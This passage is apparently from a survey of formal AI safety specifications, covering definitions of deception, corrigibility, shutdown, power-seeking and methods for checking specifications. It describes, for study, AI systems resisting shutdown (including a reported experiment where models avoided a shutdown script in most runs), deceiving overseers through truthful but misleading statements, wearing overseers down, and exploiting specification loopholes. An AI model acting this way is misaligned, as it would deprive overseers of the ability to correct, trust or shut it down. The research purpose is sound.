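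In another game, *T* has to guess a number that only *S* can see. *S* usually gains when *T* is right, but one time in ten it gains more by misleading *T*. Training *S* without influence failed here, because *S* can gain only by influencing *T*. Shielding produced the best honest policy.

The shield checks every possible situation, so passing it amounts to a proof, though only within the game. Checking them all was possible because the first game has two situations and the second has six. Both games last one round, *T* never changes its strategy, and the shield must start from a policy that people already know is safe. Sahbane and colleagues say that checking every situation may become infeasible for realistic problems.

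### Misleading people with the truth

Suppose a man selling a car with a failing gearbox tells a buyer, truthfully, that the car passed its last inspection, which did not cover gearboxes. The buyer pays as though the gearbox were sound. The seller mentioned the inspection only to get the sale, and does not believe the gearbox is sound. He has deceived the buyer under all three clauses, none of which depends on whether *S*'s words were true. *AI Deception* (2025) points out that definitions based on false statements miss cases like this.

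A proof that an AI never deceives its overseer would have to cover every situation *s* and every statement φ on some list Φ:

∀ s. ∀ φ ∈ Φ. ¬Deceives(AI, overseer, φ, s)

People have to choose what goes on the list. An AI that wants its own design approved could accurately report only the faults in a rival design. The overseer would then have true beliefs about each fault but might wrongly conclude that the rival is less safe. If the list covers only individual faults, this doesn't count as deception. People also have to choose the alternative policy for the intention test, and that choice affects the verdict much as the default does for harm.

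The behavioural test of belief has another gap. An overseer who approves every request would act the same way whether or not the requests were safe. The overseer therefore has no belief about their safety under this definition, so the AI cannot deceive the overseer about it. An AI could satisfy the specification by wearing its overseers down until they approve requests without reading them.

The clauses can also count innocent behaviour as deception. Suppose a driver offers a lift to a traveller who wrongly thinks the last train has gone. The driver wants the traveller to accept and has no belief about trains. The traveller would have refused if she had known a train was coming. All three clauses hold even though the driver has misled nobody, because they do not require *S* to have caused the false belief. Some errors on the cautious side are acceptable in a specification, but this one might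 stop an AI from helping anyone whose decision depends on a mistaken belief.

### Systems without clear beliefs

We can work out what an agent in a small game would do if it had observed something else, but this is harder for a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If we tell a model that φ is false to see how it behaves, we may change its beliefs or lead it to play a role. The test might then reveal little about what the model believed before the test.

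Researchers disagree about how to define deception when an AI's beliefs are unclear. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that deception requires a system to mislead others while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, and urges caution in using the word when experiments cannot show this. The definition by Ward and others is less strict and requires only that the system not believe the falsehood. If a specification forbade deception only in the stricter sense, an AI with no stable beliefs could mislead people and still satisfy it.

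*AI Deception* takes the opposite approach and defines deception without referring to the deceiver's mental states. An AI deceives if its signals systematically produce false beliefs that lead people to act in the AI's favour. This definition suits systems whose beliefs nobody can identify. But someone has to decide which actions favour the AI and how often it must mislead people for this to be "systematic". An AI that was honest for years and misled people once, when it mattered most, might not count as deceptive.

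Other recent definitions try to keep belief and intention while making them measurable:

- *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as deliberately concealing or inventing factual information to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. It gives separate formulas for intention and behaviour, and both must be present. The human definition that it adapts also covered emotional information, so an AI that feigned distress to sway someone might fall outside it.
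- *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks a model how likely its answer is to be correct and how committed it is to defending that answer. A model that gives 40 percent for correctness and 90 percent for commitment has a gap of 50 points. The paper accepts that these reports do not establish what the model believes. A model that lies in its answers can also lie in its reports.
- *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces "belief misalignment", a measure of how far a conversation leaves the listener's beliefs from the truth. It matched human judgments of deception better than four earlier measures, and training against it significantly reduced deception. But a model could do well on this measure and still mislead people about facts that the measure does not track.

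These measures are useful for comparing and training models, but they are less suitable for a proof. A theorem about a model's scores would cover deception only to the extent that the scores measure it, and people would have to judge how well they do.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separates whether a system's behaviour is deceptive from whether deception explains that behaviour. Old poker programs bluffed and cost gamblers money, but this does not show that they intended to deceive. For an AI already in use, people may care only about its behaviour. Before letting it train a successor, they would also want to know why it behaves as it does, because that helps predict what it will do in new situations.

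## Formal definitions of corrigibility and power-seeking

A specification against harm or deception has to be right before the AI is run. Corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown, would let people fix their mistakes afterwards. It also seems easier to define, because it concerns a shutdown button rather than everything people value.

### The conditions of 2015

The standard conditions come from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI corrigible if it does at least these things:

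1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Most goals conflict with these conditions, because an AI that maximises almost anything will get more of it by staying on and keeping its present goal. Soares and colleagues therefore studied the smaller problem of designing an AI with a shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes, for the AI's normal task, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the AI shuts down when someone presses the button but has no reason to prevent or cause the press. The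 AI should also build successors only if they obey the button. Within these limits, it should maximise U_N.

The obvious combination is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press with probability one half. By deceiving them the AI can cut that probability to 10 percent, and by alarming them it can raise it to 90 percent. Either trick takes effort that reduces the value of the task to 9. The AI's expected score then depends on how much shutting down is worth:

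| Value of shutting down | AI does neither | AI deceives them | AI alarms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An AI that values shutdown too little does best by deceiving people, and one that values it too much does best by frightening them, perhaps by doing deliberate harm.

### Making the AI indifferent

A fixed value for shutdown will not stay right for long, because the AI's prospects change as it works. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, recalculates the value. If the AI has taken action *a* and someone presses the button, its utility becomes

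U_S + E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The middle term adds the utility the AI would have expected from carrying on, and the last term subtracts the utility it expected from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI will not give up any expected task value to change the chance of a press.

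A proof assistant could check this theorem, but the theorem does not stop the AI from pressing its own button. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives an expected value of 10, and the AI builds the arm. The theorem allows this because it measures task value on the assumption that nobody presses the button, and the arm raises that value. An AI that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

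The AI also has no reason to build successors that obey, because it plans as though the button will never be pressed. If it writes software to control the machines on a building site, for example, it will not spend even a second on code that makes them stop when the button is pressed.

Soares and colleagues object to the seemingly simpler approach of penalizing an AI for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button. They argue that an AI with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of deception. In their view, people should not build a system that searches for ways to harm them, even if they expect the search to fail. Any specification made of prohibitions has this problem. A proof could show that the AI never does anything the specification defines as deception, but the AI would still have a reason to mislead people.

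### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the person giving the orders. In their causal model, the AI acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI responds. The system then shuts down or continues, and the human ends up with some utility *U*, with zero as the neutral level. An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

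1. Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the AI and any subagents shut down with probability 1.
2. Vigilance: the AI ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse on average than shutting down, given what the human can observe.
3. Caution: shutting down would leave the human with an average utility of at least zero.

Without the condition of caution, an AI could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never turn it off.

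Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable AI gives the human an average utility of at least zero. The vigilant human asks the AI to stop whenever continuing would be worse, and the AI obeys, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and the caution condition requires that always shutting down give an average utility of at least zero.

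They also prove that obedience and vigilance together keep the human in control if the human's values change. Suppose an AI manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction, then does the opposite, which is what the user really wanted. The user benefits, but would be worse off if their values changed, for instance if they came to value obedience itself. Obedience and vigilance rule this out for every change of values that leaves the human vigilant, and no weaker pair of conditions is enough.

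The guarantee concerns averages, so it allows some behaviour that people would dislike. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. They say the AI could not avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their definition seems to allow this in some cases. Suppose nine plans in ten gain 1 and the tenth loses 5, for an average gain of 0.4. If the AI hides which plans are bad, a vigilant human lets them all proceed and gains 0.4 on average, rather than the 0.9 they would gain by stopping the bad ones if the AI revealed them. The AI is shutdown instructable in both cases.

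Proving that an AI meets the definition would also require a formal description of what is good for the human, since vigilance and caution both refer to *U*. Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who had this description could have the AI maximise it, and that corrigibility was meant to protect people who had got it wrong. Vigilance depends partly on the overseer, who must never miss a case in which shutdown is needed. A proof about the AI alone could therefore show at most that if the overseer is vigilant, the AI is beneficial.

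### Five scores in strict order

Nayebi's bounds on agreement were an argument for choosing a small set of objectives, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five. The starting point is a proof that no single reward can secure all the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain class. In these environments the AI can tamper with its own reward, and some catastrophes earn it points. Nayebi therefore gives the AI five separate scores:

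| Priority | Score | How the AI gains or loses points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | Gains 1 for waiting for approval; loses 1 for acting without it or turning itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Loses points for changing the expected chance that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | Gains 1 if everything it says is true; loses 1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Loses points for changing other listed features of the world, such as the power supply |
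| 5 | Task | Gains or loses up to *B* points for the result |

The AI maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a safety failure. If *B* is 1 and every irreversible step lowers the low-impact score by at least half a point, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. A lie then lowers the weighted sum by 12 points, and could raise it by at most 5 for low impact and 2 for the task.

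The main theorem concerns a one-round game between a human and an AI, neither of which sees everything. The AI can act at once, propose an action and wait, or turn itself off. Every optimal policy waits, leaves the off switch working, says only true things, avoids irreversible steps, and pursues the task only within those limits. This holds regardless of how rational the human is or what each side can see.

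The definitions are narrower than their names suggest. An AI that says nothing gets the highest score for truthfulness, just as an empty list counts as sorted. The car seller who truthfully mentions an inspection that did not cover the gearbox gets the same score. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible AI can leave people worse off, because a human may approve a bad action. To show that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless, as Carey and Everitt do.

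### When the scores are learned

In practice a network would have to learn these scores from data. For the one-round game, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ C (ε_plan + 4 ε_model)

Here failure means acting without approval, lying or taking an irreversible step. The term ε_plan is how far the AI's plan falls short of the best one, ε_model is the error in the learned total score, and *C* shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. With the weights above, *C* is 3.2. To keep the risk of failure below 1 percent, the combined error in brackets must stay below about 0.003 points, whereas the penalty for a single lie is 12 points.

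Nayebi concludes that the rest is an ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the scores accurately. The abstract describes the error as a mean squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error in any situation. Developers usually measure average error on a sample. A network could have a low average error and still be badly wrong in a rare but important situation, and an AI that maximises the learned score may seek out that situation.

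The bound for several rounds is much weaker. It multiplies the error by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

where *T* is the number of rounds and γ is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score for a round. The smallest margin is less than α₄, while the largest score is more than 4α₄, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Over ten rounds the multiplier is then at least 435 million. The real risk may be far below the bound, but a guarantee of this kind is no use for an agent that works for hours.

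Two other guarantees have similar problems. Nayebi models gradual loss of control as a score from 0 to 1, and designers rate how much each action changes it. Even if nothing else goes wrong, the proof shows only that the chance of near-total loss within ten rounds is at most about 95 percent. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds requires every safe round to yield at least *B*, the most the task can yield, and even then it allows for no error.

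The theorem covers successors by assuming that the action that creates a new agent copies the five scores into it. This is sensible for software that people control, but it does not cover an AI that helps people design a different kind of successor, which is the task for which people most want an alignment solution.

An attacker might also overwrite the scores. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the conditions. The same argument earlier ruled out a perfect test for harmful programs. Nayebi also proves that, for a fixed number of steps, a randomised check can run in a reasonable time and need reveal nothing about the agent except whether it is safe. The check covers only those steps, so an agent that waited longer to break the conditions would pass. A check that relied on sampling would also have to accept some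 small risk, because sampling can't distinguish a risk of zero from one in a trillion.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies any given goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts shutdown. It meets the conditions that the AI shut down when the shutdown button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goal. An extension covers successor AIs. The method doesn't itself ensure that the AI keeps the human informed or that shutdown is harmless, so people still have to specify these well in the original goal.

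### What counts as shutting down

All these definitions rely on a variable that records whether the AI has shut down. Shutdown is easy to observe for a program on one computer, but Soares and colleagues ask what an AI should do if it is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every machine at once may endanger people nearby, while dismantling the work first requires parts of the AI to keep running for days. Carey and Everitt also consider an AI that runs an electricity network and one that has passed its work to other agents.

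For current language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability that the model produces the marker that ends its output. This probability is easy to compute, but a model can end its output while a program it started keeps running elsewhere.

A specification of corrigibility must also define what counts as a request to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind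 later tested three leading models and found that resistance disappeared when they explained that complying meant continuing to ask for problems. A specification that required only that a model "shuts down when asked" would not settle which of these messages counts as asking.

Some researchers try to remove an AI's interest in how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. They measure usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. In an example from Thorstad, an agent can press a button to extend a run from two steps to five and reach more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects fewer coins on average, yet both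 get the maximum usefulness score. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins available in the longer run increases. People might accept that loss for an AI they don't understand, but they would not learn its size from a proof that the AI was "maximally useful".

### Power as average attainable value

An AI could obey every shutdown request and still gather money, computers and influence between requests. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a goal *R* gives each state a reward. A reward *t* steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. If V*_R(s) is the largest total reward that the agent could collect starting from state *s*, its power there is

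POWER_D(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

where the average is over goals drawn from a distribution *D*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent is already there. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

In a small example, moving left leads to a single final state A, while moving right lets the agent choose between final states B and C. Suppose only the final state matters and the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so moving right is best with probability 2/3. With 99 final states on the right, the probability would be 99 percent. If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 after moving left, which is the average of one draw, and 2/3 after moving right, which is the average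 of the larger of two draws.

An agent with a randomly chosen goal will probably avoid being shut down, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

Turner and colleagues prove a version that does not assume identical rewards. Any three different rewards, such as 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. Moving left is best in the two cases where A gets the 3, and moving right is best in the other four. The general theorem applies when the possibilities on the right include a relabelled copy of those on the left, and the agent can reach each set only by moving in that direction. Then, for any distribution of goals, at least as many of its rearrangements favour moving right as moving left. A related result covers shutdown for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of rewarding the possible final outcomes make it best not to die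 immediately.

### Which goals and which options

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which take the best possible action in every state. Trained systems rarely do this, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Turner later came to think the focus on optimal policies was misguided, while still finding the theorems interesting. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extend the result to any decision-maker whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, including ones that choose imperfectly. The extended result relies on someone being able to redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing its goal.

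The extension does not show which goals an AI will have. Designers try to choose good goals, so counting all possible goals may reveal little about the ones an AI ends up with. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent that values being shut down above everything else will shut down, however many rearrangements of its values would have made it resist. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar narrowed the count to goals that would have led to perfect performance in training, and treated each as equally likely. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered an albino one. This is a good reason to reject equal likelihood, but it doesn't establish the right probabilities.

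The number of options depends on how someone draws the model. Suppose we replace A in the small example with three shutdown states that differ only in the colour of a light on the machine. If all five final states still have independent rewards, moving right is best with probability 2/5 instead of 2/3. Thorstad makes the same point with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Either people could make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states was a poor guide. A proof assistant would accept the theorem for either way of drawing the states.

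The theorem matters mainly to people deciding whether to worry about power-seeking. Someone writing a specification needs only the measure, and could require that no action raise the AI's power by more than some limit. They would then have to choose *D*, and that choice could determine the result. If every goal in *D* gives its whole reward to being shut down, a shut-down AI has the greatest possible power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) tries several other definitions of power and finds that in many situations they cannot rank an agent's options. Its conclusions are more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A limit might therefore be easiest to apply to the most extreme cases, which people also most want to prevent.

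Even with an agreed *D*, the measure covers only the AI's own options. An AI gains power when a hospital puts it in charge of a larger budget, even if it uses the money exactly as the hospital wishes. A limit on power alone would permit an AI to release a pathogen and then delete itself, because it would lose power by doing so. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others. They cite experiments in which agents that reduced a human's influence over the future behaved as adversaries, and agents that increased it were helpful. A specification could instead forbid the AI to reduce what people are able to achieve. It would then need a list of human goals to average over, and a model of what people could do with and without the AI.

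## Checking that a specification says what people mean

A proof that an AI is corrigible is only as useful as its definition of "corrigible", and a person has to decide whether that definition is right. Researchers have tested several groups of people and found formal specifications less readable than supporters often suggest, so engineers also use methods that depend less on reading.

### How well people read formal specifications

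Engineers often describe behaviour over time in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic also allows measured quantities and time limits. For example, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether 62 adults could use such formulas to judge a robot's behaviour in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a specification, and had to say whether the specification was valid (every plan that met it would win), allowed a losing plan, or could not be met by any plan.

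Suppose the robot must bring the flag home to win, but the specification only requires it to reach the flag within 20 steps and never touch an opponent. A robot that stops at the flag can meet this specification without winning. A reader may still call the specification valid because they imagine the robot carrying the flag home.

Participants gave the right answer 45 percent of the time on average. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Replacing the formula with indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did slightly better, but the 13 who knew them well were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues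 also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic. They used an opening round with 90 students to find revealing questions, then put versions of them to three more groups:

| Group | Errors in turning a formula into English | Errors in turning English into a formula |
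|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

One formula in the study was "Red until Green", about a panel of coloured lights. If the red light stays on forever and the green light never comes on, the formula is false, because "until" in this logic requires the green light to come on eventually. About half of the 57 students thought it was true, as did nine of the 11 and two of the researchers. The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always", without which a rule may apply only to the first moment. Greenman and colleagues began the project after two of them heard a research talk whose introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

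Programmers also struggle to judge specifications written in a language they use at work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written assertions about functions' results were correct. They recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

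The hardest assertion concerned a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. Explanations in English did not help overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

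The incorrect assertions in this experiment all rejected some correct results, so it gives only indirect evidence about specifications that are too weak. Weak specifications are more dangerous because a failed proof won't expose them. Participants rated how completely each assertion described its function, and for correct assertions these ratings had a correlation of just 0.18 with the share of bugs the assertion could catch.

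Most of these readers spent about two minutes on each item, whereas experts reviewing an alignment specification would have months. Earlier experiments by Rick Vinter, summarised by Siu and colleagues, found that years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy best. Vinter also found that when a formula mentions real things, readers fall back on everyday reasoning about them, which readers would be prone to do on every line of a specification about harm or shutdown.

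Nobody has measured how well experts review a long safety specification, but a study could use the design that *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) sets out for shorter texts. Readers will be given five specifications and asked questions about them, including some that the text does not answer. A sixth specification contains a deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory.

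### Testing a specification on examples

We can check a formula against particular cases instead of asking whether it is right in general. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of case: inputs the specification should allow, inputs it should rule out, results it should accept and results it should reject. The paper illustrates these with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, and returns −1 if the number is missing.

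| Test | Faulty specification that fails it |
|---|---|
| Allow the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Requires every number to be larger than the one before |
| Rule out the list 3, 2, 3 | Checks only the length of the list |
| Accept −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Accepts only positions within the list |
| Reject 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Accepts any position that holds a 20 |

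Logical formulas can't be run directly, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a tool that converts them into code that returns yes or no for a given case. They asked six AI models to write specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Many of the test cases came from contestants who had devised inputs to break each other's programs.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 78 percent of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 58 percent, but would have scored 77 percent if the tests had included only cases that a specification should accept. The difference comes from specifications that also accepted something wrong, which only cases that should be rejected could reveal. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct programs for 153 of 187 problems it had specified wrongly, so being able to solve a problem did not guarantee being able to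 specify it.

People testing a definition of manipulation have no equivalent of Codeforces's official judge, which checks whether answers are right, and they will disagree about some cases. The cases they agree on would still be enough to reject a bad definition.

### Watching a specification run

Animating a specification can turn up cases that nobody thought to test. ProB, a tool for specifications written as states and operations, shows the current state and lists every operation that the specification allows next. The user picks one, sees the new state and continues. Someone exploring a specification for a lift might find "move" on the list while the doors are open.

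Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in a follow-up also called *STL*. Their participants also judged whether a specification guaranteed a win, but could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group answered directly, while the other two first had to steer the robot through example plans. They could call a specification valid only after finding three plans that met it and won, or invalid only after finding one that met it and lost. The software told one of these two groups whether each plan met the specification.

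The groups that produced examples took about twice as long, but they scored 66 and 67 percent, compared with 62 percent for the group that only answered. The difference was not statistically significant. When a specification was faulty, people who approved it were more likely than those who rejected it to have produced plans that met it. They had found good behaviour that the specification allowed and stopped looking for bad behaviour that it also allowed.

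One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Someone animating a safety specification should likewise pick the operations that an AI with bad aims would pick. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could also search for borderline cases and show them to the reviewer.

### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A rule of the form "if A happens, then B must follow" holds whenever A never happens. Verification engineers call this vacuity. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) the example is a rule about requests and acknowledgements:

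G[0,5](request ⇒ F[0,10] acknowledgement)

Suppose a specification requires that any request in the first five seconds receive an acknowledgement within ten seconds. A system that receives no requests satisfies this rule, even if it has no code for acknowledging anything. To detect this, the engineer writes a second formula, which says that no request arrives in the first five seconds. If the system's recorded behaviour satisfies the second formula, then it satisfies the first only vacuously and doesn't show whether the system can acknowledge requests.

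Hardware and software engineers have known about the problem since at least 1994, when Beatty and Bryant named it "antecedent failure", as *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) recounts. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers (programs that search all of a system's possible behaviours) now look for vacuity as a standard step. It adds that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks people commonly use to decide whether an AI agent has finished a job.

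A specification can also fail because its assumptions contradict each other, in which case every conclusion follows from them. A simple precaution is to have the verifier try to prove something false from the same assumptions. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory. They may still be contradictory if it fails, because the verifier may have missed the contradiction.

### Breaking the program on purpose

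In mutation testing, engineers make a small change to a verified program, such as deleting a line or replacing "<" with "≤", and run the verifier again. If the changed program still passes, the specification may be too weak to rule out the error.

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) built *MutDafny*, a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to programs in the Dafny language. They ran it on 794 programs, examined 284 of the undetected changes by hand, and found five real specifications that needed strengthening. They had to check by hand because some changes are harmless. For example, if a program sets a value to zero and overwrites it before using it, changing the zero to a one has no effect, so a specification should not rule it out.

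*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automated the sorting. The tool runs the original program and the changed one on the same inputs until their results differ. One program in the collection calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given limit. When the only rung is at height 463 and the limit is 1, the right answer is 462. The specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 also passed. The changed program and the input that produced different results form a certificate, which anyone can check by running Dafny.

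The tool also tries to prove that a specification is strong, meaning that it allows exactly one result for each permitted input. If *P* is the condition on inputs and *Q* relates inputs to results, the main thing to prove is

∀ x, y, y′. P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ∧ Q(x, y′) ⇒ y = y′

Of 3,910 verified programs from two collections, 85 percent had weak specifications. People had labelled 218 of the specifications by hand as strong or weak. They got 20 wrong, and in 19 of those cases they had called a weak specification strong. Participants in the reading experiments showed the same tendency to approve.

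A strong specification may allow exactly one result, and that result may still be wrong. The test for strength is also too strict for rules about an AI's conduct. A rule against resisting shutdown should leave the AI free to do almost anything else, so it will always count as weak. Mutation can produce examples of what the rule permits, but somebody has to decide whether each one is acceptable.

### Structured review

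People who design reviews assume that reviewers do better with a fixed list of things to look for than with a request to read carefully. I know of no experiment that settles this for formal specifications.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) gives a detailed procedure from a project in which one person directed AI agents that wrote and proved a compiler and designed much of a computer chip.

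The person first writes the objective in ordinary prose. A critical review then checks it for contradictions and gaps, checks which cases it covers and which it deliberately leaves out, and ranks suggested changes, listing the benefits and drawbacks of each. An interview follows, and the person's answers are recorded. This produces a full set of requirements in prose, along with tests of success that nobody may change later. The agents write the formal specification only after these steps. Hickey also requires that every check be able to fail, because a check that always passes gives no information.

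Reviewers have to read the definitions as well as the main statement. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* shows this with a Lean file that proves 2 + 2 = 5. The proof is valid because the file uses a number system with only one number, so 2 + 2 and 5 are the same number.

Review of this kind does find faults. Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected a sample of successful solutions to their own benchmark and judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent poor translations of the original task. Nobody knows how many faults such inspections miss, and Hickey gives no figure.

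### Restating a specification without seeing the requirement

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses AI in two steps to check whether a specification agrees with its requirement. One model translates the specification into English without being shown the requirement. A second model, which isn't shown the specification, compares that translation with the requirement. The steps are separate because if one model were shown both texts, reading "sort a list" would bias it towards interpreting the formula as sorting.

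In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list. The specification defines the result as the original list from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model describes the result as containing every element except the last. The second model compares this description with the requirement and flags that the program removes the last element instead of the first.

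Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. They had planted faults in some pairs. In others they had rewritten the specification without changing its meaning, so that a model could not succeed just by noticing edits. The table gives the average of two rates, the share of faithful pairs that the method accepted and the share of faulty pairs that it rejected:

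| Language | One model sees both texts | Same, with a list of what to look for | Blind restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |

Most of the improvement came from accepting more faithful specifications. In Lean, blind restatement missed about 12 percent of the faulty ones, while the single model with the list missed 4 percent. Approving a bad specification is worse for safety than questioning a good one, so on these figures the single model, which is also the simpler method, would be the better choice in Lean. In Dafny, blind restatement missed about 5 percent and the single model about 8 percent.

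The method caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications when Amster and colleagues let the first model see the requirement. The benefit of restating also depends on which model makes the comparison. In a variant where that model also saw the specification, the strongest model they tried did about as well with a single question and the list.

Most of the planted faults in Isabelle and Rocq reversed the statement, which is easy to spot. All the specifications were short. A hundred-page definition of harm would need a long restatement, and the reader might lose track of the restatement as easily as of the definition.

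### Simplified certificates

A restatement in English can be wrong, and no proof assistant can check it. Hickey's agents instead restate the specification in simpler formal terms, and Lean's kernel checks that the restatement follows from what they proved. If *S* is the proved statement and *S′* the restatement, the kernel checks

S ⇒ S′

The reader can therefore underestimate what the agents proved, but *S′* never guarantees more than *S* does. The most familiar kind of certificate is a test turned into a theorem. For example, a proof that a program sorts every list implies that the program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3.

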